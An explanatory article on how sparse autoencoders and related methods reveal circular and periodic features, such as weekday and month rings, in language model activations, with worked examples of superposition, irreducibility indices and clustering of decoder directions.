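# How sparse autoencoders reveal periodic and multi-scale features in language models

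## Sparse autoencoders and the idea of one direction per feature

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network trained to rebuild those activations using only a few of its many thousands of units, called latents, at a time. A latent is zero on most tokens. When it is active, it adds one fixed vector, its decoder direction, to the rebuilt activation. The decoder directions make up the SAE's dictionary. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or legal terms, which is why SAEs became a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into understandable parts.

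An SAE may have one latent for Monday and another for Tuesday, but a list of latents doesn't show that the two are related. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) examined groups of decoder directions from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found the weekdays in order around a circle, along with similar circles for the months and the years of the twentieth century. It is still an open question whether a model represents the weekdays as seven separate properties or as a single circular one. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) argues from experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and two other models that the weekdays behave like seven discrete states that happen to be arranged in a circle.

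### Activations and superposition

These activations mostly come from the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer in a transformer, the design behind most language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Rotating the whole space, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything by itself, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

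A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably represents far more than 512 features, or properties of the text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) proposed that networks represent the extra features by using directions that are only almost perpendicular. The number of such directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a tiny network has to store five features in two dimensions. When the features are active most of the time, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five, arranged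 as the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon illustrates how superposition works and the interference it causes. If one feature is active with strength 1 and a later layer reads each feature by projecting onto its direction, the result is 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours (72° away), and −0.81 for the two far corners (144° away). The nonzero values for inactive features are interference. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the −0.81, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31. But if two features at non-neighbouring corners are active together, the result is only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the inactive feature between them. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, because the arrangement is tolerable only if such coincidences are rare.

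### Two claims in one hypothesis

Behind all this stands the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols, an activation x is a sum

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction, each number fᵢ gives the strength of one feature, and most of the fᵢ are zero on any given token. Engels and colleagues separate two claims that this formula runs together. One is that every feature is one-dimensional, a single number along a single line. The other is that the activation is a sparse sum of features. They dispute only the first. A circle needs two coordinates, so it cannot be one fᵢ times one vᵢ, but it can perfectly well be a two-dimensional term in a sparse sum.

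Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the older definition had conflated one-dimensionality with mathematical linearity, meaning that features combine by addition and grow more intense by scaling. Unlike Engels's second claim, Olah's does not include sparsity. He thinks linearity matters much more than one-dimensionality, because most interpretability work could continue with little change if some features had several dimensions, whereas many questions would reopen if features did not add and scale. He also suggested using continuity to distinguish a multi-dimensional feature from a set of one-dimensional features that occur together. For example, if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a real circle.

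In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) adopt a distinction between a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are single directions, and a weak form, in which some are. They list the weekday and month circles, along with spirals for numbers, as counterexamples to the strong form. The weak form is compatible with these examples, but also with nearly any other finding, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. They counted 612 papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, a substantial fraction of which assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools, including SAEs.

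*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a reason to make that assumption. It writes the sparse-sum claim as activation = Az, where the columns of the matrix A are directions and z is a list of non-negative strengths with at most K above zero. It then proves that if the inputs are varied enough to exercise every combination of features, any description that is efficient in both dictionary size and description length either matches this one or sometimes needs at least twice as many active features. But a token that names a day names only one, so "Monday" and "Tuesday", taken as separate features of that token, would not seem to occur in combination as the proof requires.

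### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, we can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning and dates back to the 1990s. Two 2023 papers applied SAEs to it in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, studied small open models with 512 and 1,024 dimensions, and *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer.

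An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent values z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here b and c are learned offsets, each row of the matrix E is the pattern that one latent looks for, and each column of D is that latent's decoder direction. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, on average over a great many tokens:

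‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent values times a constant λ, which the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction.

Cunningham and colleagues used the same vectors for E and D, but most later SAEs keep them separate. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a small example of why this can help. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" lie at an acute angle, projecting onto the "cat" direction also picks up some of "happy". A reading vector perpendicular to "happy" recovers "cat" exactly, and vice versa. The best vector for detecting a feature can therefore differ from the vector that represents it. Later work that compares latents by their geometry generally uses the columns of D.

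The sum ‖z‖₁, known as the L1 penalty, is one of several ways to enforce sparsity:

- L1 charges for the total size of the latent values, which sets many of them to zero but also shrinks those that remain.
- TopK keeps the k largest latent values for each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK applies the same cut to a whole batch of tokens at once, so that one token may use more latents than another while the average stays at k.
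- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and lets values above it through unchanged.

Researchers quickly scaled up these kinds of SAEs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained L1 versions with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's production model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK version with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 and reduced the share of dead latents to 7%. However, when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted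 text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

A low score on the training objective does not show that the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space, yet have no interesting structure. The objective also does not reward keeping the parts of a circular feature together.

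### One token through a three-latent autoencoder

Suppose activations have two dimensions and an SAE has three latents, for Monday, Tuesday and Thursday. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the offsets are zero, the encoder uses the same vectors as the decoder, and TopK keeps one latent. The model's activation on the token "Tuesday" is x = (1.12, 1.66).

| Latent | Decoder direction | Projection of x | Value after TopK | Contribution to x̂ |
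|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 1.12 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 | 2.00 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Thursday | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.10 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6), and the squared error is 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01. If all three latents had kept their values, x̂ would have been (2.24, 1.66), with a squared error of about 1.25. The error would have been larger because the Monday and Tuesday directions overlap, and the SAE would have counted the overlap twice.

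The same numbers show the shrinkage that L1 causes. If we drop the TopK rule, set λ to 0.4, and choose the latent values that minimize the objective, only the Tuesday latent remains active, but its best value is now 1.8. Raising it to 2.0 would cut the squared error from 0.05 to 0.01 but increase the penalty from 0.72 to 0.80, so the objective would rise from 0.77 to 0.81. Gao and colleagues give this bias as one reason for preferring TopK.

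Someone who inspected only the latent values would see that the Tuesday latent is on and the Monday and Thursday latents are off. They would need to inspect the dictionary to see that the three directions lie in one plane, with Monday closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

### Cosine similarity and principal components

Researchers compare directions using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the toy dictionary, it is 0.6 for Monday and Tuesday, 0 for Tuesday and Thursday, and −0.8 for Monday and Thursday. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, it would be 0.62 for neighbours. When a group of decoder directions has high mutual similarity, their latents may share one low-dimensional feature. But directions on opposite sides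 of the same circle have a similarity close to −1, so pairwise similarity is not enough to determine which latents belong together.

Principal component analysis (PCA) helps one look at such a group. It subtracts the mean from a cloud of points and takes as the first component the direction along which the points vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. (Formally, the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, in order of decreasing eigenvalue.) Plotting the points on two or three components gives a low-dimensional picture of the cloud. Unlike an SAE, PCA cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions, and it generally uses all of them to describe each point. Cunningham and colleagues found their SAE latents more interpretable, on average, than principal components.

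The leading principal components do not always contain the structure of interest. Gupta and colleagues fed Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days, and applied PCA to the activations at the weekday token. The first component mostly tracked the clock time. The weekdays formed a ring in the plane of the second and third components, where differences between days made up 96% of the variance, so a plot of the first two components would have shown the ring edge-on. Olah warns that a clean plot of the first few components does not prove that the rest are noise, since a model may bend a curve through further dimensions to keep nearby points distinguishable.

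A circle in a PCA plot does not show that a language model has a circular feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) produced such a circle without a language model. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occur in each chunk of a Wikipedia corpus, took the twelve yes-or-no variables for the names of the months, and plotted the first two principal components. The months formed a circle because of the way their names co-occur in text, even though each month was a separate one-dimensional variable by construction. When they trained a small autoencoder to compress the whole vocabulary, its directions for the twelve months also formed a circle. A circle of months could therefore come from one circular feature or from twelve one-dimensional features, and we need other evidence to tell which.

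### Where sparse autoencoders stand

The reputation of SAEs has suffered since 2024. *Position*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, reviews two large evaluations in which SAEs performed poorly. In one, a classifier that used SAE latents did no better than one that used the raw activations across 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. In the other, prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAEs at making a model bring up a given concept. In response, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority in 2025.

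Peng and colleagues think that these tests measured the wrong thing, because the researcher always named the concept beforehand and there are many other tools for known concepts. They think the strength of SAEs is in discovering unknown concepts, such as what in a headline predicts that people will click on it, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. They acknowledge that SAEs have recently done better on known concepts too. The distinction is fair, and the search for circles is mostly discovery. Nobody specified the days of the week in advance for the GPT-2 autoencoders, although someone still had to group the latents and recognise the week when it appeared.

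## What counts as a circular, periodic or multi-scale feature

Whether the weekdays form one circular feature or seven separate ones depends partly on the definitions of "circular" and "feature". Researchers also use "periodic" for three different observations and "scale" for at least four, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

### Three uses of "periodic"

The calendar results concern circles in activation space, where some two-dimensional projection of the activations puts the values of a concept in order around a ring. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turn this into a statement about distances. They write each date as a fraction of the year, so that two dates differ by some δ between 0 and 1, and require the distance between their projected activations to be

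2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

If months lie on a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance between neighbouring months should be 0.52, including between December and January, and months half a year apart should be 2 apart. A line would put December and January at opposite ends, and unordered clusters would put every pair at the same distance. For each shape, Tiblias and colleagues find the linear projection that fits best and measure its error on held-out activations. In small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, a circle fitted dates best when the prompt asked who had acted first, but clusters fitted best when it asked who was born in a given season. The shape is therefore a property of a model's activations in a particular context, not of the concept of a date alone.

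A periodic latent is an SAE latent that fires at regular intervals of some variable, for example on years ending in 7. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper on calendar circles, mentions earlier work that found linear features for numbers with the same remainder after division by 10. A latent for Tuesday is not periodic in this sense because it fires on a single word, not at regular intervals.

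"Periodic" can also refer to a peak in the Fourier spectrum of a model's representations of the integers. To compute the spectrum, one feeds the model 0, 1, 2 and so on, treats each coordinate of the activation as a signal along the number line, and breaks the signal into waves. A peak at period 10 means that some part of the activation repeats every ten numbers, but that part need not form a circle. If a model stores +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones along a single direction, the spectrum has a sharp peak at period 2, but the representation is just two points on a line. A single latent can also produce several peaks. One that fires only on every tenth integer produces peaks at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2.

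### Four uses of "scale"

| Sense of scale | Fine end | Coarse end |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical resolution | the year 1987 | the 1980s |
| Generality of the concept | one neighbourhood of San Francisco | cities |
| Duration | a single token | a whole document |
| Distance within the dictionary | two neighbouring decoder directions | the layout of thousands of them |

How long a latent stays active doesn't depend only on its numerical resolution or how broad its concept is. For example, a latent for the 1980s has coarse numerical resolution but may fire on only one token, while a latent for the narrow concept of French tenancy law may stay active for pages.

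Generality and distance seem to be related. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* describes Anthropic's idea of building a tree of concepts by comparing dictionaries of different sizes and linking each broad latent to the narrower ones that replace it in a larger dictionary. But according to the post, a tree doesn't seem able to explain a circle such as the days of the week, because it can't show that Sunday leads back to Monday.

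### Irreducible features

Any two features can be plotted on a plane, so having two dimensions is not enough to make something a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues require that it cannot be broken up. They begin with a broad notion, in which a feature is any function that assigns a point in d-dimensional space to each input on which it is active. Over a large body of text, it produces a cloud of points. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the cloud divides its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

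- Separation: the two groups are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- Mixture: the cloud has two parts that are never active on the same input, p = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂ with w above zero, and b is zero throughout p₁.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

Latitude and longitude are an example of separation. Every place has both, but Engels and colleagues count them as two features if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. A Gaussian cloud (a bell curve in several dimensions) is also separable, because some rotation always makes its coordinates independent. Their example of a mixture is a one-hot code for the current token's language, a list with a 1 for that language and a 0 for every other. Each token is in only one language, so the code splits into a yes-or-no feature for each language.

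Noisy activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace each condition with a measure of degree. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that a reveals about b, and the minimum runs over all rotations and all ways of dividing the coordinates. A value near zero means that the feature is separable. For two-dimensional clouds they try 1,000 angles, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid, and compute the information from the counts. The ε-mixture index is

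M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

where the maximum runs over every direction v and every offset c. In two dimensions, this amounts to laying a thin straight band across the cloud and asking how large a share of the points one band can hold. The half-width of the band is ε times the root-mean-square distance of the points from its centre line. If a single band holds most of the points, one direction of the plane goes unused on most inputs, as it would in a mixture. A high value therefore counts against irreducibility.

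### What the indices give for a perfect circle

Suppose points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and ε is 0.1. If the centre line of the band passes through the middle of the circle, the points' root-mean-square distance from it is 0.71. The band then extends 0.071 on each side of the line and holds about 4.5% of the points. But the line can be placed anywhere. Moving it to 0.887 from the middle raises the root-mean-square distance to 1.13 and widens the band to 0.113 on each side, so its outer edge just reaches the rim. The circle runs almost parallel to the band there, so the band holds about 22% of the points. No other band holds more, so the index of a perfect circle is 22%.

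The same formula gives values for the other examples:

| Cloud of points | Separable? | Mixture index at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | yes | 8% |
| Latitude and longitude, if independent and uniform | yes | 11% |
| Uniform circle | no | 22% |
| Seven equally common points around a circle | no | 29% |
| One-hot code for ten equally common languages | no | 90% |

The circle looks more like a mixture than the Gaussian does. Fixing the offset at zero would reverse this, giving a mixture index of 4.5% for the circle and 8% for the Gaussian, but the offset has to be free because the definition allows any shift. A low mixture index is therefore not evidence of a circle. The separability index distinguishes the two, at roughly two bits for the circle (on the 40-by-40 grid) and zero for the Gaussian.

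A fixed cut-off would also be hard to defend. Engels and colleagues judged one synthetic cloud with a mixture index of 17.84% unlikely to be a mixture and another with 25.90% likely to be one, and a perfect circle scores between the two. They concede that the degree of reducibility their measures give is "possibly subjective". The indices work better for ranking candidates. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a researcher's reading notes, most groups of GPT-2 latents have a mixture index above 0.4 and a separability index below 0.2, so a clean circle would stand out on both.

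Strictly, the definition classes seven exact points in a ring as a mixture, and so as reducible, even though they are in perfect circular order. A band around the line through two neighbouring points contains at least two sevenths of the points, however thin it is, whereas the index of a continuous circle falls towards zero as ε shrinks (it is 7% at ε = 0.01). Engels and colleagues do not require a feature to be continuous, but they note that continuity would lower the index. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the weekdays behave as seven discrete states, only noise and variation within each day keep the ring from being classed as reducible.

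### Superposition with planes as well as lines

Engels and colleagues use irreducible features to restate the superposition hypothesis. Their multi-dimensional version writes an activation as

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

where each fᵢ is an irreducible feature of one or a few dimensions and each matrix Vᵢ places it in its own subspace of the activation space. As in ordinary superposition, features outnumber dimensions and are mostly inactive. Any two subspaces are nearly perpendicular, in the sense that a unit vector from one and a unit vector from the other never have a dot product larger than a small δ in absolute value. Finally, features must be independent of each other on the inputs where they are active together.

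The last condition is new and strict. Texts about skiing mention December more often than August, so a skiing feature and a month feature would not be independent wherever both were active. Taken literally, the hypothesis would require merging them into a larger feature, then merging that with any other features that depend on the season.

Subspaces also take up more room than lines. A d-dimensional space can always fit about e^(Cdδ²) nearly perpendicular directions, for some constant C. Engels and colleagues prove that it can fit (1/m)·e^(Cdδ²/m²) subspaces of up to m dimensions. For planes, the exponent is a quarter as large, so if the constant stayed the same, a space guaranteed to hold 10¹² directions would be guaranteed to hold only 500 planes. They take this to suggest that models use multi-dimensional features only where a concept needs them. The inference is rather weak, because the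 formula gives the number of planes guaranteed to fit, and the upper limit they prove is far higher. The formula also assumes the worst case, in which every feature has the full m dimensions.

### What a circle refutes

Engels and colleagues first titled their paper "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear" and later changed "Linear" to "One-Dimensionally Linear". The dispute is largely about whether that qualifier is needed. Lee and colleagues call the calendar circles inherently non-linear, but a circle can be linear under the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin. Moving along the ray for "Tuesday" changes its intensity, and moving around the circle changes the day. Each ray behaves like a one-dimensional feature for a single day, which is why linear probes and steering vectors can work on a circular feature. The GPT-2 data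 fit this description quite well, since Engels and colleagues found that the ring's radius varies with intensity, which makes the structure closer to a cone than a circle.

Another of Lee and colleagues' counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis is more serious. Some recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer) store a token's position in concentric layers, so the size of a vector, rather than its direction, encodes the position. Unlike a circle, this breaks the rule that scaling a vector changes only the intensity. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) write an activation as a sum of terms ρ·v, where ρ is a feature's strength and the unit vector v may vary with the feature's value. The one-dimensional hypothesis is the special case in which v never varies.

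A circular feature is therefore consistent with the additive claim, but perhaps only because that claim has become too vague to be falsified. In the comments under his post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith says that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue the hypothesis, and calls this a common move. If features could have any number of dimensions, the entire activation space could count as a single feature. Irreducibility is meant to rule this out, so the weaknesses of the two indices also matter for the larger dispute.

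Even a precise definition leaves some freedom in choosing the feature. Lee and colleagues recall a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, which suggested a non-linear representation, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. Similarly, when weekdays lie on a circle, the sine and cosine of the weekday's angle are linear quantities, although the weekday itself is not a single linear quantity.

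A post from Apollo Research raises a different objection, which applies under either definition of linearity. If someone described an activation space by listing its features and when each is active, and let any nearly perpendicular directions represent them, a copy built from that description would lose the order of the weekdays. That order is the interesting finding, and the superposition hypothesis doesn't predict it. According to the post, even adding the correlations between features would not capture everything that matters. Such structure is probably common, the post suggests, and researchers probably noticed circles first because they are easy to plot and because earlier work on modular arithmetic had led people to look for them.

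### A statistical definition and a causal one

The definition of irreducibility doesn't consider how the model uses a feature, a limitation that Engels and colleagues acknowledge. Whether latitude and longitude count as one feature or two depends on which places the texts mention, even if the model stays the same. They might be nearly independent in a world atlas, but in a corpus about Japan, whose main islands form a long arc, knowing one would narrow down the other considerably. A ring could also pass both tests even if no later layer used it.

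An appendix to Engels and colleagues' paper gives an alternative to the statistical definition, based on interventions. It uses a fixed set of prompts, such as the 49 questions that ask for the day a given number of days after another, and some summary of the output, such as the highest-scoring weekday. A subspace is a "representation space" if, for any two prompts, transplanting that part of the activation from one into the other makes the model give the first prompt's answer. The full activation space always passes this test, so the subspace of interest is the smallest one that passes. If it has more than one dimension, the representation is multi-dimensional in a causal sense. Engels and colleagues kept the statistical definition because the causal one needs a task chosen in advance, which rules it out for unsupervised discovery. Interventions can still show whether the model uses the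 candidates that the statistical test finds.

### Why circles form

Prieto and colleagues got a circle of months from word counts alone. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why that happens. Their theory concerns word embeddings, an older kind of model that gives each word a fixed vector based on how often it appears near other words. Such a model in effect builds a large table whose entry for two words is roughly

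log( P(i, j) / P(i) P(j) )

or how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. The principal components of the word vectors are the leading eigenvectors of this table.

How strongly two months are associated depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so April and June are about as strongly associated as September and November. In a twelve-by-twelve table of these associations, each row is therefore the row above it shifted by one place, wrapping around at the end. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves. Nearly every frequency has two, a sine and a cosine, with the same eigenvalue and so the same amplitude. Plotting the once-a-year cosine against the once-a-year sine gives a circle.

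The theory also predicts what lies beyond the first two components. If the association between words decays exponentially with the time between them, the wave with n cycles per year has amplitude

√( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

where σ is the decay length, measured in half-years (the formula is exact only for a very large number of evenly spaced words). With σ = 1, the once-a-year wave is 1.9 times as strong as the twice-a-year wave. The slowest waves dominate, so the first two components show a clean ring and the later ones add ripples. Modell and colleagues had found such bends when they plotted the weekday and month activations of Mistral 7B in three dimensions. From above they look like rings, but they weave up and down through the third component.

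Historical years run in a sequence with two ends, unlike the calendar, which repeats. Karkada and colleagues derive an open curve for these years, whose components still oscillate but do not complete a whole number of cycles. They found this shape both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in language models. Oscillation in a representation is therefore not evidence that anything about the concept repeats.

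Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry pairing two months from a co-occurrence table of 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings (they left out "May", which is also a verb). The rest of the vocabulary carries the season, because "ski" goes with December and "beach" with August. The deletion changes only 144 entries, while the large eigenvalues reflect all the seasonal words together. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but using the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it. Correlations between words are thus enough to put the months in order, at least in word embeddings, which weakens Apollo Research's objection in this case.

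Karkada and colleagues prove these results only for word embeddings. The agreement with language models is empirical, and word counts cannot explain everything that happens in those models. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is the month, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer.

Modell and colleagues study what can be inferred about a concept from the shape of a curve. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the days of the year with the number of days between two dates. If each value has its own direction, and directions change continuously with values, then a circular concept must produce a closed loop and an interval must produce an open curve. They also assume that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d². For unit vectors, the squared straight-line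 distance between two points on the curve is then 2 − 2g(d²), which for small d is approximately −2g′(0)·d². Each small step along the curve is therefore a fixed multiple of the corresponding step in the concept, and so is the length of any path. Two points far apart on a bent loop may be close in a straight line, but the distance along the loop is still proportional to the distance in the concept.

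Modell and colleagues tested this on embeddings of dates from an OpenAI model, reduced to a few principal components. Distance along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order but did not fit an even timeline, because recent years were further apart. A logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, raised the correlation to 0.99. They chose that scale after the even one had failed, so it is better treated as a hypothesis to check on other models.

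A curve might bend into more dimensions than it seems to need because bending helps the next layer tell its points apart. That layer can easily read only linear functions of an activation. On a flat ring of seven days, any linear readout that gives 1 for Tuesday and depends only on the distance from Tuesday also gives 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday. A readout can give 1 for Tuesday and exactly 0 for every other day only if the ring bends through six dimensions. This benefit is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, since similar bends appear in word embeddings, which have no later layers to read them.

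The ripples carry finer information. Karkada and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the year from the leading components of its word embedding, and the estimate became more accurate with each faster wave they included. For a concept with one dimension, such as time, they prove that a linear probe can keep the squared error within a bound that roughly halves when the number of components doubles. The slow waves give the approximate date and the fast ones narrow it down, so a single curve can hold several numerical scales.

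## Finding calendar circles by clustering decoder directions

Researchers must find a cloud of points before they can score it with the separability and mixture indices. Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions, and almost any plane through that space shows nothing of interest. Engels and colleagues used SAEs to narrow the search. They expected an SAE to represent a single circular feature with many latents that have similar decoder directions, so groups of similar directions would be good places to look.

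### Earlier hints

Two discoveries from 2023 had already pointed to periodic structure. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token's embedding to mark its position in the text, from 0 to 1,023. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) applied PCA to these vectors in GPT-2 small. Three principal components explained 90% of the variance, and the positions formed a helix in those three dimensions. Yedidia found a clear helix in eight of the nine GPT-2 models examined. A helix explains why others had seen waves in individual coordinates and a periodic pattern in the cosine similarities between positions.

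The position vectors form a helix, which is a circle when viewed along its axis, so Engels and colleagues do not claim to have found the first circle in a language model. But a weekday circle represents a concept from the text, while the position vectors are a lookup table that stays the same regardless of the text's subject.

The other hint came from an SAE. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "7" into "8". They trained an SAE on the vectors that feed one such head in Pythia-1.4B, an open model. For each number below 100, they looked for the latent whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit often shared this latent. In a group such as 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93, an average of 58.5% of the numbers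 shared the most common latent.

To check that the SAE had not created this pattern, Gould and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the last digit. The probe's ten directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the SAE's. The probe also gave the correct position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 other tokens, including months and letters. Some individual neurons also spiked at every tenth number. These periodic latents each have a single direction, so they do not by themselves require a multi-dimensional feature.

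### From a dictionary to a picture

The method first groups decoder directions into clusters. The simplest version links every pair of directions whose cosine similarity is at least a threshold T, then treats each connected group as a cluster. Opposite sides of a circle can end up in the same cluster because a chain of neighbours connects them. With T = 0.5, seven directions evenly spaced around a circle form one cluster because neighbours have a similarity of 0.62, even though the most distant pairs have a similarity of −0.90. Five evenly spaced directions would not be linked, because their neighbours have a similarity of only 0.31.

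For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering, which divides the directions into a chosen number of groups using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from their similarities. They found this difficult to run on the larger dictionaries for Mistral 7B, an open model, so they linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster.

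The next step isolates what one cluster contributes. They run the SAE on many activations, set every latent outside the cluster C to zero, and decode the rest:

r = Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the latents i in C

where zᵢ is a latent's value and dᵢ its decoder direction. They discard tokens on which no latent in the cluster is active. If C contains the weekday latents, r keeps what those latents contribute on the token "Tuesday" and drops the contributions of latents for the topic of the sentence or the style of the writing.

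One could instead apply PCA to the decoder directions alone. A commenter on the Apollo Research post tried this for the GPT-2 weekdays and recovered the right order, but the circle was much harder to see. The commenter also noticed that the weekday latents tend to fire on several days with different strengths. The reconstructions combine the decoder directions in those proportions, which are missing from a plot of the directions alone.

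Finally, Engels and colleagues apply PCA to the reconstructions and look at the planes formed by components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. They either inspect the plots by eye or compute the separability and mixture indices in each plane and average each index across the planes. They rank the clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. A perfect circle would score about 1.6 in its own plane, but *Notes on Geometry Papers* reports scores below 0.12 for most GPT-2 clusters.

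### Why one circle should yield many directions

Engels and colleagues justify the method by appealing to the sparsity penalty. They reason that if only two decoder directions spanned the plane of a circle, both latents would have to be active at nearly every point, since otherwise the feature would be a mixture. The penalty discourages this, so the SAE should learn many directions in the plane and use only a few at a time.

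Latent values cannot be negative, so two directions can represent only points in the wedge between them, and covering a circle centred on the origin takes at least three. If three directions are 120° apart and the circle has radius 1, representing a point midway between two of them requires both latents at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. For a point lying exactly on a direction, the penalty is λ. Adding more directions narrows the gaps and reduces the penalty for points between them.

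With enough directions, a single active latent is nearly sufficient. If n directions are evenly spaced and each point uses only the nearest, the average squared error is

½ (1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n))

which is 0.06 for seven directions, 0.02 for twelve and 0.006 for twenty-four. The SAE keeps gaining from extra latents, and the similarity between neighbouring directions keeps rising, which is what the clustering needs.

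But the argument assumes that the SAE has spare latents and uses them this way. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative they call compact capture, in which a small, fixed group of latents together represents the whole curve. The directions in such a group can be perpendicular. Clustering by cosine similarity would then cut every link between them and put each latent in its own cluster. The method could therefore miss a circle when the SAE represents it with the fewest latents. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that similarity between directions "need not suffice to find manifolds".

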